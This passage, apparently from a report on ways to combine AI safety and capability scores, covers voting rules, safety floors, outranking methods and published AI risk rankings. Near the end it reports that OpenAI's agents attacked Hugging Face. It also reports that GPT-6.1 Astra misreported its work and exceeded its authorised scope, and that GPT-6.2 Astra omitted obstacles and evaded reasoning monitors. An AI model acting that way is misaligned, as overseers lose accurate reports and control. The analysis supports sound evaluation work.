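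It is less clear whether criteria for AI systems contain this information. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out that differences may not be meaningfully comparable across criteria with different scales or levels of difficulty. In that case, the sizes of the scores can't help order a pair of systems. B's lead over A on refusal is larger than A's lead on task success, but changing the units could reverse that.

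### Early tests on leaderboards

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) proposed eight voting rules for leaderboards in *Vote'n'Rank*, treating each task as a voter. Most of these rules produce ties in the running table. B and C each take one first, one second and one third place, so any rule that only counts places ranks them equal. A ties with them under plurality, which counts only first places, and under the Copeland rule, which subtracts the number of rivals that beat a system from the number it beats.

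Rofin and colleagues tried several of the rules on GLUE, a set of language tasks with results for 30 systems. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often an added system changed the order of the original two.

| Rule | Changes of order, on average | Tied systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 1 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 6 |
| Plurality | 5.3 | 25 |
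| Borda count | 8.0 | 0 |

The Copeland rule is more stable than the Borda count but leaves more ties. Plurality hardly ranks the systems, since most of them never come first on any criterion. The choice of rule can also change the winner. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, the Borda count produced the same winner as averaging, but Copeland and plurality did not.

Zhang and Hardt (2024) restated Arrow's theorem for benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, then measured how much instability occurs in practice. Their measure of diversity is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and 1 when their disagreements cancel out completely. A, B and C have a diversity of 1 because each system's ranks on the three criteria add up to the same total. Including D lowers diversity to 0.62.

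For benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt took the top 20% of models and searched for the group of weaker models whose addition would most change their order. In more than half of the 11 benchmarks, some model moved by at least half the length of the list. For the seven benchmarks with only 26 models, half the list is just two places, because the top 20% is about five models. The more diverse benchmarks were generally more sensitive to such additions, with a correlation of 0.61 between diversity and the share of pairs that changed order.

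Adding models to a benchmark doesn't change the other models' average scores, so for seven benchmarks that use averages, Zhang and Hardt instead replaced some of each task's correct answers with random ones. This keeps the order of the models on each task but shrinks the differences between their scores, which has the same effect as lowering the task's weight. The benchmarks' sensitivity to this change had a correlation of 0.96 with their diversity. On an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, changing the task weights could move one of the 100 models about 45 places without making any task count more than twice as much as another.

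The trade-off follows partly from how the question is posed. If all criteria rank the systems in the same order, neither new weights nor new systems can change the result. The trade-off still matters for comparisons of safety and capability, because an evaluator who adds criteria for the different rankings they give should expect a less stable overall ranking.

### Finding cycles and reversals in real results

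In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues ask when voting can work despite Arrow's theorem. They use results on the 57 subjects of MMLU from HELM, a suite that records several metrics for each language model. Within each subject, they treat each metric as a voter, counting higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers as better. On formal logic, three models produced the same cycle as A, B and C.

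| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two metrics to one. A search over many groups of three models and three metrics found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. However, a subject could easily have one by chance, because more than 20 models form over a thousand groups of three, and even random rankings by three metrics produce a cycle in one group in 18.

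Under the Borda count, adding one model to the 15 most accurate ones changed the order of at least one existing pair in 44 of the 57 subjects. In the Llama-2 example from the first section, which comes from the world history questions, the new model was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude-3-Opus. Adding it moved Claude-3-Opus from third to fifth, below GPT-3.5.

### Three patterns that prevent cycles

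Majority voting gives an inconsistent ranking only for some combinations of individual rankings. *Beyond Arrow* examines three patterns in the individual rankings that guarantee a consistent majority ranking. Under these patterns, majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain.

Rankings are single-peaked if the evaluator can arrange the models along a line so that, on each criterion, models rank lower the farther they are in either direction from the top-ranked model. Model size might provide such a line, with smaller models ranking higher on speed and larger ones on accuracy. When rankings are single-peaked, the middle model of any three on the line never ranks last among them. A, B and C cannot be arranged this way because each ranks last on one criterion.

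Rankings are group-separable if every set of models splits into two groups such that each metric ranks one group entirely above the other, though metrics may disagree about which group is on top. Group-separability and single-peakedness guarantee a consistent result only when the number of metrics is odd. Under the third pattern, distance-restriction, any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

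On questions about human aging, three metrics each ranked a different model first, but their rankings were single-peaked. GPT-4-0613 was in the middle and beat each of the other models on two of the three metrics. It beat a later version, GPT-4-1106-Preview, despite being 2.2 percentage points less accurate, because its answers took 0.07 seconds less and were 0.03 bytes shorter on average. A vote doesn't account for the size of these differences, and many buyers would prefer the more accurate model.

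### How often majority voting works

Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics on each of the 57 subjects, which gave 198,702 combinations of rankings. Majority voting was consistent in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes. At least one of the three patterns held on all 57 subjects in 46.5% of the pairings of model sets and metric sets.

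These figures depend heavily on the choice of metrics. Four of the six metrics measure accuracy and differ only in how strictly a model's answer must match the correct one. The other two are time and answer length. The next table breaks down the results for sets of three metrics.

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
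| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

When two of the three metrics are versions of accuracy, they nearly always outvote efficiency, so a consistent result is expected. The last row is the real test of voting between competing goals. Three random rankings of the same sets of models would be consistent about 82% of the time, so majority voting did no better than random rankings when the metrics measured different things. (The published random baseline of 66.64% is lower because it includes larger sets of metrics, and an even number of votes often leads to ties that do not fit into a ranking.)

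Most of the model sets contained only three to five models, which also makes consistent majority voting more likely. For the single set of nine, the published figures imply that majority voting over one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics was consistent in at most about one in six cases.

Disagreement does not always cause a cycle. In 760 cases, a different system came first on each of accuracy, time and length, as in the running table. At least one of the three patterns held in 256 of these cases (34%).

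### A protocol and a shortlist

In the procedure *Beyond Arrow* recommends, the evaluator turns each metric into a ranking and tests for the three patterns. If one of them holds and guarantees a consistent result, majority voting provides the ranking. If none holds, the majority ranking may still be consistent, so the evaluator checks it directly. If it contains a cycle, one model may still beat every other, and the evaluator can recommend that model. Otherwise, the evaluator reports the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. The choice from this shortlist depends on the application's priorities.

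If each subject has a consistent ranking, the evaluator can combine the 57 rankings by choosing the most central one, much like a median. This final step does not work if some subjects have cycles.

In the running table, the protocol produces a shortlist of A, B and C, which is also the Pareto front, but the two can differ. If D's honesty score were 0.75 instead of 0.20, D would beat A on refusal and honesty. This would create a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so all four would be on the shortlist, even though C beats D on every criterion. An evaluator should therefore remove dominated systems first. Removing them can't affect the remaining comparisons, because majority voting satisfies independence.

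Two other collections of results, PMLB and OpenML, compare classifiers on many data sets. They show how much the protocol can accomplish when the three patterns are rare.

| Collection | Criteria | Data sets | A pattern holds | Consistent ranking | One classifier beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMLB | Accuracy and two kinds of robustness | 63 | 17 | 51 | 60 |
| OpenML | Accuracy, training time and test time | 80 | 4 | 40 | 61 |

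Naming a winner is often easier than justifying a full ranking. On 18 of the 19 OpenML data sets without an overall winner, the protocol still ruled out at least one classifier.

Sampling error also affects the votes, because a tiny lead counts as much as a large one. Gordienko and colleagues randomly resampled the MMLU questions for the cases where accuracy, time and length gave a consistent ranking. The original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the new samples on average, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

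None of these tests includes honesty or refusal of harmful requests. The closest to a safety criterion are the robustness metrics in PMLB, which measure how well a classifier performs on altered data. So we don't know how often safety and capability criteria would produce cycles. Two refusal tests that rank models almost identically could outvote a capability test as easily as two versions of accuracy outvote time. If refusal, task success and honesty do conflict, the results for one accuracy and two efficiency metrics are probably a better guide than the 93.65%.

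### Users as voters

Voting theory was designed for people, and some leaderboards let people vote. On LMArena, a user submits a prompt, sees answers from two language models and picks the better one. A Bradley–Terry model then gives each language model a single quality score, chosen so that the differences between scores best explain which model won each comparison.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single score can hide whether every user has a favourite among the top models. Suppose 60% of users rank six models from 1 to 6 and the other 40% rank them from 6 to 1. In a second population, 60% of users also prefer the lower-numbered model in any pair, but everyone's favourite is model 1, 2 or 3. The Bradley–Terry method ranks the models from 1 to 6 in both cases. The top three include every user's favourite in the second population, but in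 the first they are the three models that 40% of users rank lowest.

Haghtalab and colleagues therefore want every large enough group of users to find a suitable model near the top. They call a list of the top k models locally stable if, for each model outside the list, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. The top three in the first population fail this test because 40% of users, more than the limit of a third, prefer model 6 to all of them.

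The new method builds a list in rounds, each adding models that suit many of the users whom the list does not yet serve well. A simulation based on LMArena data generated users whose rankings varied around the average rankings for 20 categories of prompts. The Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and top five when users in each category were very similar, and for the top five when they varied moderately. Both versions of the new method passed for lists of every length.

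The evidence comes mostly from these simulated users. The proven guarantee for a list of k models allows about 16/k of users to prefer some model outside the list, so it guarantees nothing for lists of 16 or fewer. The method also must choose which models each user compares, so Haghtalab and colleagues could not run it on votes LMArena had already collected.

A majority means something different when the voters are users instead of criteria. If the software company, the regulator and the newsroom from the first section vote on the systems in the running table, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, just as with the criteria. But all three buyers rank D last, while the refusal criterion ranks it above A. If the voters are a population spread evenly over all possible weights, as in the rank acceptability calculation, the cycle disappears and the majority ranking is C, A, B, D.

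A user's vote already reflects how that person balances the criteria, so the evaluator doesn't have to supply weights. The evaluator does need votes from the right people, though, and those voters need to see the behavior that matters. Someone who compares two answers to their own prompt learns little about how a model responds to other people's harmful requests.

### Is one vote per criterion an equal weighting?

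Giving each criterion one vote can amount to weighting the criteria equally. This is largely true of the Borda count, which is an equally weighted average of places. But weighting places equally is different from weighting scores equally. D would gain a place by adding just over 0.05 to its task success or just over 0.35 to its honesty, and the Borda count treats these gains as equal.

When majority voting counts each criterion in proportion to its weight, A beats B if refusal has less than half the weight, B beats C if honesty has less than half, and C beats A if task success has less than half. So weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 produce the same cycle as equal weights. If one criterion has more than half the weight, the majority ranking is the same as that criterion's ranking. Giving each criterion one vote is therefore a much weaker claim about importance than giving each equal weight in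 an average.

The objection applies most strongly to the list of criteria. If the evaluator adds a second refusal test with the same results, the Borda count becomes 9 for B, 8 for C, 5 for A and 2 for D. With a third such test, refusal has three of the five votes and determines the majority ranking, which puts A last. Voting removes the need for a common scale, but whoever writes the list still decides how much influence each concern has.

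Rofin and colleagues offer two ways to limit this. One splits a single vote among the tests in a group. The other first combines the rankings within each group, then uses one ranking per group in the final election. Either method restores the original result when the refusal tests are identical. Both give the groups equal influence, so someone still has to decide whether refusal and honesty are two groups or one group called safety.

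An evaluator can also publish the weights at which the result changes. Under a weighted Borda count, B leads C in the running table if honesty has less than a third of the weight, and A leads B if refusal has less than a quarter. But these thresholds depend on which systems are compared. Without D, A leads B whenever refusal has less than a third of the weight.

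## Safety floors and other limits on trade-offs

Averages and votes both allow compensation, in which high scores on some criteria make up for a low score on another. Suppose a new system, G, is added to the running table with scores of (0.98, 0.25, 0.95). The 0.25 means that it answers three out of four harmful requests. With equal weights, G still has the highest average, 0.727, ahead of C with 0.717. It also wins a majority vote because it beats every other system on task success and honesty.

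A weighted average trades one criterion against another at the same rate at every score level. With equal weights, a gain of 0.01 on task success makes up for a loss of 0.01 on refusal, whether refusal is falling from 0.95 or from 0.05. A larger weight on refusal increases the gain needed to offset that loss, but the required gain is still the same at every refusal score. If task success and honesty share the remaining weight equally, a refusal weight of 0.36 puts C back ahead of G, but a system with scores of (1.00, 0.25, 1.00) would still beat C.

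Choosing the penalty for a safety failure is also hard. Mannion and colleagues ask whether a self-driving car that hits street furniture should lose 10 points, 100 or a million, and regard any such number as arbitrary. The rules below limit compensation in other ways and are listed roughly from mildest to strictest.

### The geometric mean

The weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

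x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x_d^w_d

With equal weights, C gets 0.709, A 0.680, B 0.675 and D 0.404. Hypervolume with a reference point of zero gives the same order, since a single system's hypervolume is the product of its scores. G gets 0.615 and drops from first place to fourth.

When scores are multiplied, trade-offs depend on proportional changes, so halving the refusal score cancels out a doubling of task success. The closer a score is to zero, the larger the gain needed elsewhere to offset a further drop of the same size. As with hypervolume, the result depends on where the scale starts. After min-max scaling, A, B and C each score zero on one criterion, so all three tie at zero overall.

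The geometric mean gives little weight to safety improvements near the top of the scale. Raising the refusal rate for harmful requests from 0.99 to 0.999 prevents 90% of the remaining harmful answers, but it raises the overall score only as much as a 0.9% relative improvement in task success.

### Soft maximin

A maximin rule chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, propose softer versions for AI agents that learn from rewards. Each version transforms the value of every objective and then adds the results. Exponential loss aversion (ELA) uses

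f(x) = 1 − exp(−cx)

where c is a positive constant. The curve flattens as x rises, so improving a low score adds more than improving a high one. In the running table, c = 1 gives the order C, A, B, D, the same as an equally weighted average. B overtakes A once c passes about 2.1, and at c = 10 the order is C, B, A, D, the same as ranking by the lowest score. The constant therefore controls how soft the rule is.

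ELA gives large gains nearly the same value. The split-function version, SFELLA, keeps the ELA formula for losses but uses ln(cx + 1) for gains, so the value keeps rising as gains grow. Zero represents taking no action. All the scores in the running table are above zero, so SFELLA treats them as gains and, with c = 1, also ranks the systems C, A, B, D.

Smith and colleagues tested these functions in four gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares. In each game, the agent receives one reward for completing its task and another, called the alignment reward, for avoiding side effects.

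- BreakableBottles: the agent delivers two bottles and may drop one on the way if it carries both at once. A dropped bottle breaks.
- UnbreakableBottles: the game is the same, but the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
- Sokoban: the agent has to move a box out of its way. The quick method pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good.
- Doors: the agent can walk around a corridor in 10 moves, go through doors and leave them open in 6, or close them behind it in 8. The last option is the desired one.

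The comparison method was a thresholded rule, under which an agent first seeks an alignment reward up to a set level and only then pursues the task. Smith and colleagues ran each game with the original rewards and with either reward multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, for 36 versions in total. They judged the agents by a separate score that counted one unit of side effects as heavily as 10 to 50 units of task reward. The table shows average scores during learning, with the original rewards and with the task reward multiplied by 100.

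| Game | ELA | SFELLA | Thresholded rule | ELA, ×100 | SFELLA, ×100 | Thresholded rule, ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 4.6 | 5.6 | 2.6 | −16.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 18.1 | 27.4 | 26.4 | 1.9 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| Sokoban | 10.6 | 11.1 | 10.9 | −1.7 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| Doors | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.5 | −27.9 | 4.9 | 4.0 |

SFELLA beat the thresholded rule in 23 of the 36 versions, including seven of the nine for BreakableBottles, but many of the differences were small. Smith and colleagues found no clear best performer overall. After 5,000 rounds of training, all the methods had learned the tasks about equally well, so the results mainly concern how many mistakes an agent makes while learning.

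Multiplying the alignment reward by 0.01 made all five methods in the study fail on the game Sokoban. They scored about −15, compared with about 11 for the best methods under the original rewards. On UnbreakableBottles, all five still scored about 28 or 29. The Sokoban result suggests that limiting how much good performance can compensate for harm may not protect against a harm that is scored as trivial.

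### The minimum score

The strict version ranks each system by its lowest score, as the cautious buyer in the first section did:

min(x₁, x₂, …, x_d)

The order is C, B, A, D. G gets 0.25. The minimum uses only a system's own scores, whereas minimax regret compares each system with the best one available to each buyer.

Improving on other criteria can't make up for a system's lowest score. Even if B's task success and refusal both rose to 1.00, its honesty score of 0.55 would still keep it below C. The order also depends on how each criterion is scaled. If we measure refusal from 0.5 instead of 0, B comes first with 0.55, C comes second with 0.40, and A drops to last with 0.

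Smith and colleagues note that when an agent has dozens of objectives, almost every action makes something slightly worse, so an agent that follows a strict maximin rule may do nothing. They suggest that the agent ask a human when its rule excludes the action with the highest plain sum across objectives and the agent has no other usable plan.

The minimum also treats safety and capability alike. A very safe system with a task success of 0.20 ranks below G. That makes sense for a buyer who needs all three qualities, but it doesn't reflect the view that safety in particular should not be traded away.

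### Safety floors

A safety floor is a minimum score L on a safety criterion s that no other score can make up for. A system is eligible only if

xₛ ≥ L.

A refusal floor of 0.60 excludes A and G, leaving B, C and D. D passes with exactly 0.60, even though B and C both dominate it. A floor only determines which systems are eligible, so the evaluator needs another rule to compare the rest. Pareto dominance removes D, leaving B and C. Applying the floor before or after the dominance check gives the same result, because any system that dominates an eligible one is also eligible.

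Every rule so far selects a best system, even if all the systems are dangerous. A floor can reject all of them, and a refusal floor above 0.80 would do so here. A fixed floor also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, since a system's eligibility depends only on its own score.

The evaluator has to decide whether the floor applies to a system's average result or to the result of each use. Mannion and colleagues compare an action that always earns a reward of 1 with one that earns 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both meet a floor of 1 on the average reward, but the second falls below it half the time. When safety is paramount, as in choosing medical treatments, Mannion and colleagues recommend judging the outcome of each use.

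### Lexicographic order with a threshold

A thresholded lexicographic order turns the floor into a full ranking. It compares systems first on

min(xₛ, L)

and uses the next criterion only to break ties. Scores above L count as equal to L. With a refusal threshold of 0.60 and task success as the next criterion, B, C and D tie at 0.60 on refusal, and task success puts them in the order B, C, D. A comes last with 0.50. Mannion and colleagues suggest this kind of rule for keeping the probability of a harmful event below an acceptable level.

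Below the threshold, the smallest difference on the safety criterion outweighs all the other criteria. If the threshold is 0.75, a system with scores of (0.05, 0.701, 0.05) ranks above C, whose refusal score is 0.70, even though C scores much higher on task success and honesty. The difference of 0.001 in refusal is far smaller than the measurement error of most tests. Above the threshold, an improvement in refusal from 0.76 to 0.99 has no value unless the evaluator uses refusal again as a later tie-breaker.

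### Outranking with a veto

ELECTRE, a family of methods that the French researcher Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, combines a weighted vote with a veto. System x outranks system y if two conditions hold:

- the criteria on which x is at least as good as y have a total weight of at least s
- on every criterion i with a veto, yᵢ − xᵢ is no larger than a limit vᵢ.

Suppose the criteria have equal weights, s is 0.6, and refusal has a veto with a limit of 0.20. A beats B on two criteria but trails by 0.30 on refusal, so the veto stops A from outranking B, which breaks the cycle that majority voting produced. B still outranks C, C outranks A, and all three outrank D.

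The simplest version of ELECTRE then searches for a shortlist in which no system outranks another, and every system left out is outranked by at least one system on it. Here the shortlist is A and B. C is left out because B outranks it, and A stays on despite its low refusal score because only C outranks it. If honesty has a veto with the same limit, B no longer outranks C, and the shortlist becomes B and C.

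A veto is a poor substitute for a floor because it can leave an unsafe system on the shortlist. The veto prevents G from outranking any other system, but no other system outranks G either, since G leads on two of the three criteria. G therefore joins A and B on the shortlist. A veto also depends on the gaps between systems. If every system answered most harmful requests, those gaps could be too small for any veto to apply.

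The table below collects the verdicts.

| Rule | Running table | G, if added |
|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted average | C, A, B, D | First |
| Geometric mean | C, A, B, D | Fourth |
| Soft maximin (ELA, c = 10) | C, B, A, D | Fourth |
| Minimum score | C, B, A, D | Fourth |
| Refusal floor of 0.60, then average | C, B, D (A excluded) | Excluded |
| Refusal threshold of 0.60, then task success | B, C, D, A | Last |
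| Outranking with a refusal veto | Shortlist of A and B | On the shortlist |

### Nine indicators that miss a requirement

Quality indicators for sets can also miss a requirement. *Search-Based Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example about software that adjusts its own configuration while it runs. Two search algorithms each return a set of configurations, judged by reliability and latency (how long the software takes to respond). The engineer mainly wants 100% reliability.

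The second set contains a configuration that is 100% reliable and costs less than the corresponding one in the first set, so the engineer should choose it. But the first set scores better on all nine indicators that researchers commonly use in this field. For example, its inverted generational distance (lower is better) is 0.02, against 0.27 for the second set.

This example is an illustration, not a measured failure. Its two sets have the same hypervolumes as those in the earlier software-testing example from Li and colleagues, so both examples probably use the same points with different labels. The reasoning still holds. All nine indicators assume that the engineer has no preference between reliability and latency, so their agreement doesn't show whether a set meets the requirement.

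An evaluator with a safety requirement should therefore discard the settings that fail it before calculating any indicator. In the earlier example where A has a lax and a strict setting, a refusal floor of 0.60 removes only the lax one. A stays eligible if the buyer controls the threshold, but if users can switch back to the lax setting, the floor should apply to that setting too.

### Floors in developers' safety policies

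METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviews the published safety policies of twelve AI companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). As of December 2025, nine of the policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

OpenAI defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches the High level if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, for example by giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's policy is not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches the Critical level if it could create a new kind of threat, and the policy then requires safeguards during development as well.

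Unlike a floor on refusal, these thresholds apply to capability, and crossing one raises the level of safety the model must meet. A weighted average instead lets higher capability make up for lower safety.

The thresholds are mostly descriptions rather than numbers, so deciding whether a model has crossed one takes some judgement. All twelve companies also allow for changes to their policies. METR notes that regulation adds some outside pressure. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define measurable risk tiers, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

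OpenAI also uses requirements of this kind before release. It lists a "blocking" alignment evaluation before internal use among its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI held back some large training runs while it set higher safety and security standards. It restarted one of them on August 28.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable model that had been due to launch in October, because of its safety results. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision on September 28. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. It sometimes gave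 inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved in other ways, such as being less likely to give up on difficult tasks. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. The decision to cancel the debut fits a safety floor well, because gains on one criterion did not make up for a shortfall on another.

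It is less clear that a fixed floor produced the decision. None of these reports gives a numerical limit or says when OpenAI set one. Rai also quotes Jain as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", which could describe a judgement about the model as a whole. A weighted average that put enough weight on safety could have led to the same result.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as a model for complex professional work. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

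Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. OpenAI evidently did not require the new model to match GPT-6 Astra on every measure of honest reporting. The new model may have passed a floor somewhat below GPT-6 Astra's level, or OpenAI may have weighed this weakness against other improvements. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing the limits and all three models' scores.

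### A floor is also a preference

Setting a refusal floor of 0.60 implies that no improvement in task success or honesty could make up for A's shortfall of 0.10. This is a stronger assumption about preferences than any choice of weights in an average. It also implies that the step from 0.59 to 0.60 matters more than the step from 0.60 to 0.61, although both steps change the number of harmful answers by the same amount.

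The choice of floor can decide which system ranks first. With equal weights and a floor on refusal, C ranks first for floors up to 0.70, B ranks first for floors above 0.70 and up to 0.80, and no system qualifies above 0.80. The choice of criterion also matters, since a floor of 0.80 on task success leaves only A, while the same floor on honesty leaves only C. An evaluator who knows the scores can therefore make any system on the front win by setting a floor that only that system meets, much as they could by choosing the reference point for hypervolume. Setting the floor before seeing the results prevents this.

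### Measurement error at the floor

An error of 0.01 in a refusal score changes an equally weighted average of three criteria by about 0.003, but at a floor it can turn a pass into a fail. If D's true refusal rate is exactly 0.60 and the evaluator tests 200 harmful requests, D fails the floor almost half the time. A system with a true rate of 0.58 passes about 31% of the time. If its developer can run the test five times with fresh requests and report the best result, it passes about 84% of the time.

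One remedy is to require good evidence that the true rate is above the floor. To limit false passes to about 5%, a system would have to refuse about 66% of the 200 requests. Uncertainty then counts against the developer, who can reduce it by paying for a larger test. C, with a true rate of 70%, would still fail about one time in ten.

Even a perfect test result may not show that a system meets a very strict floor. A system that refuses all 200 requests in a test could still have a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. No finite test of this kind can confirm that a system meets a requirement of 100%.

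### Are floors easier to agree on than weights?

The main argument for floors is that they require less of the decision maker than weights do. Setting a weight means deciding, for example, how much honesty a gain in refusal is worth. An evaluator can set a floor for one criterion at a time and base it on something outside the comparison, such as a legal limit or the performance of a system already in use. Changing a criterion's scale also doesn't affect which systems pass, as long as the evaluator converts the floor too.

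People with different weights can accept the same floor, which can reduce their disagreement. In the first section, the software company preferred A, the regulator B and the newsroom C. If all three accept a refusal floor of 0.60, A is ruled out and the company's best remaining choice is B, which scores 0.69 against 0.67 for C. The company then agrees with the regulator, and only the newsroom still prefers C.

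Under this agreement, the company's weighted average falls from 0.78 with A to 0.69 with B, so it has a reason to argue for a floor of 0.50 instead. The disagreement about weights can then become a disagreement about where to put the floor.

The evidence that floors are easier to justify is indirect. Chen and colleagues reviewed research on self-adaptive software and found that only seven of the 43 studies that combined objectives with weights explained why they used weights. Thresholds, such as a limit on latency, were among the most common constraints in that field. The safety policies show that competing AI companies can agree to use thresholds, but they chose different risks and levels.

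Smith and colleagues object that a suitable threshold may be impossible to specify in advance, and that people's concern about a harm may fade gradually instead of stopping at a particular level. This objection is strongest for criteria such as honesty on everyday questions, where a slightly lower score means slightly more harm. It is weaker where a law or a physical limit marks a real boundary, or where a single failure could be catastrophic.

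## How published AI safety and capability rankings combine scores

Organisations that publish AI rankings also have to combine scores without knowing their readers' preferences, and three of them use different methods. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, averages test results on separate leaderboards. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, tracks a Risk Index that reflects both a model's capabilities and how safely it behaves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, asks experts to grade companies.

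| Scheme | What it rates | Scale | How it combines scores | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dashboard, risk leaderboard | Models | 0 to 100, lower is safer | Plain average of six tests | A point on one test is worth a point on any other |
| Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform | Models | Risk Index, higher is riskier | Capability and safety together, separately for four kinds of risk | Capability counts against a model unless safety keeps up |
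| AI Safety Index | Companies | 0 to 4.3, higher is better | Average of six domain scores | Every domain matters equally |

### The AI Dashboard

The Center for AI Safety launched its dashboard in late 2025 with three leaderboards, for text, vision and risk. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, each one ranks models by their average score. The text and vision leaderboards use five benchmarks each, and the risk leaderboard uses six:

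- Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set: how much help a model gives with expert virology questions that could aid misuse.
- Agent Red Teaming: how easily attackers can make an AI agent break its rules.
- Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration: how far a model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy on hard academic questions.
- MASK: how easily pressure makes a model lie.
- Machiavelli: how often a model deceives others in text-based games.
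- TextQuests Harm: how often a model takes intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games.

Separate leaderboards for risk and capability prevent a good result on one from offsetting a bad result on the other. At launch, Gemini 3 Pro led both capability leaderboards but came ninth on risk, while Claude Opus 4.5 came second on both capability leaderboards and had the lowest risk score, 33.6. Averaging all 16 benchmarks would have given capability ten sixteenths of the weight and made Gemini's ninth place on risk hard to see. With separate leaderboards, readers can decide how much extra risk a more capable model is worth.

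This works only if the risk tests measure something other than capability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which reuses the dashboard's results, describes the tests' correlation with general capabilities as low.

Within the risk leaderboard, however, a model that is ten points worse at resisting attacks can still make up for it by being ten points better calibrated. The choice of tests also sets weights, as with the duplicated criteria discussed earlier. Two of the six tests take place in text-based games, so behaviour in games gets a third of the total weight. The newsletter gives no reason for weighting the tests equally and no margins of error for the averages.

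### The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

Concordia AI's platform tracks models from 15 developers and reports a separate Risk Index for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, so a low index for chemical risks does not offset a high one for cyber offence. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the preceding year, the highest Risk Index of any model had risen by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

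The capability scores behind these indices come from tests of dangerous skills, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities, so a higher score counts against a model, even though a buyer would usually count greater capability in its favour. The safety scores come from tests of refusal, resistance to attacks and honesty.

A simple index of this type is capability × (1 − safety). This is an illustration, not the platform's own formula. If we treat task success in the running table as a dangerous capability and refusal as safety, the risks are 0.45 for A, 0.14 for B, 0.18 for C and 0.22 for D. A could match C's risk by raising its refusal score from 0.50 to 0.80, or by becoming less capable, with task success falling from 0.90 to 0.36. A system with zero task success would have zero risk on this index, whatever its refusal score.

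That is reasonable for someone who wants to know how much harm a model could do. It is a poor guide for a buyer, who would not consider it an improvement for A to succeed at fewer tasks. A regulator who expects attackers to remove a model's safeguards would give refusal less credit than this formula does, which would make A's high capability harder to offset.

The platform also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. It works like an ordinary Pareto front but picks out the most worrying combinations instead of the best ones. In the running table, A would be the only system on it, because A has the highest task success and the lowest refusal. A is also on the ordinary front, so whether being undominated is good or bad depends on whether the front treats more or less safety as better.

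Most of the models on the platform's frontier were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. They were much more capable than other models but about as safe. An index that combined the two scores would show that they are riskier, but readers would need the separate scores to see that the added risk came from greater capability and not from weaker safeguards.

### The AI Safety Index

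The Future of Life Institute's index rates companies, not models. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine of them on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
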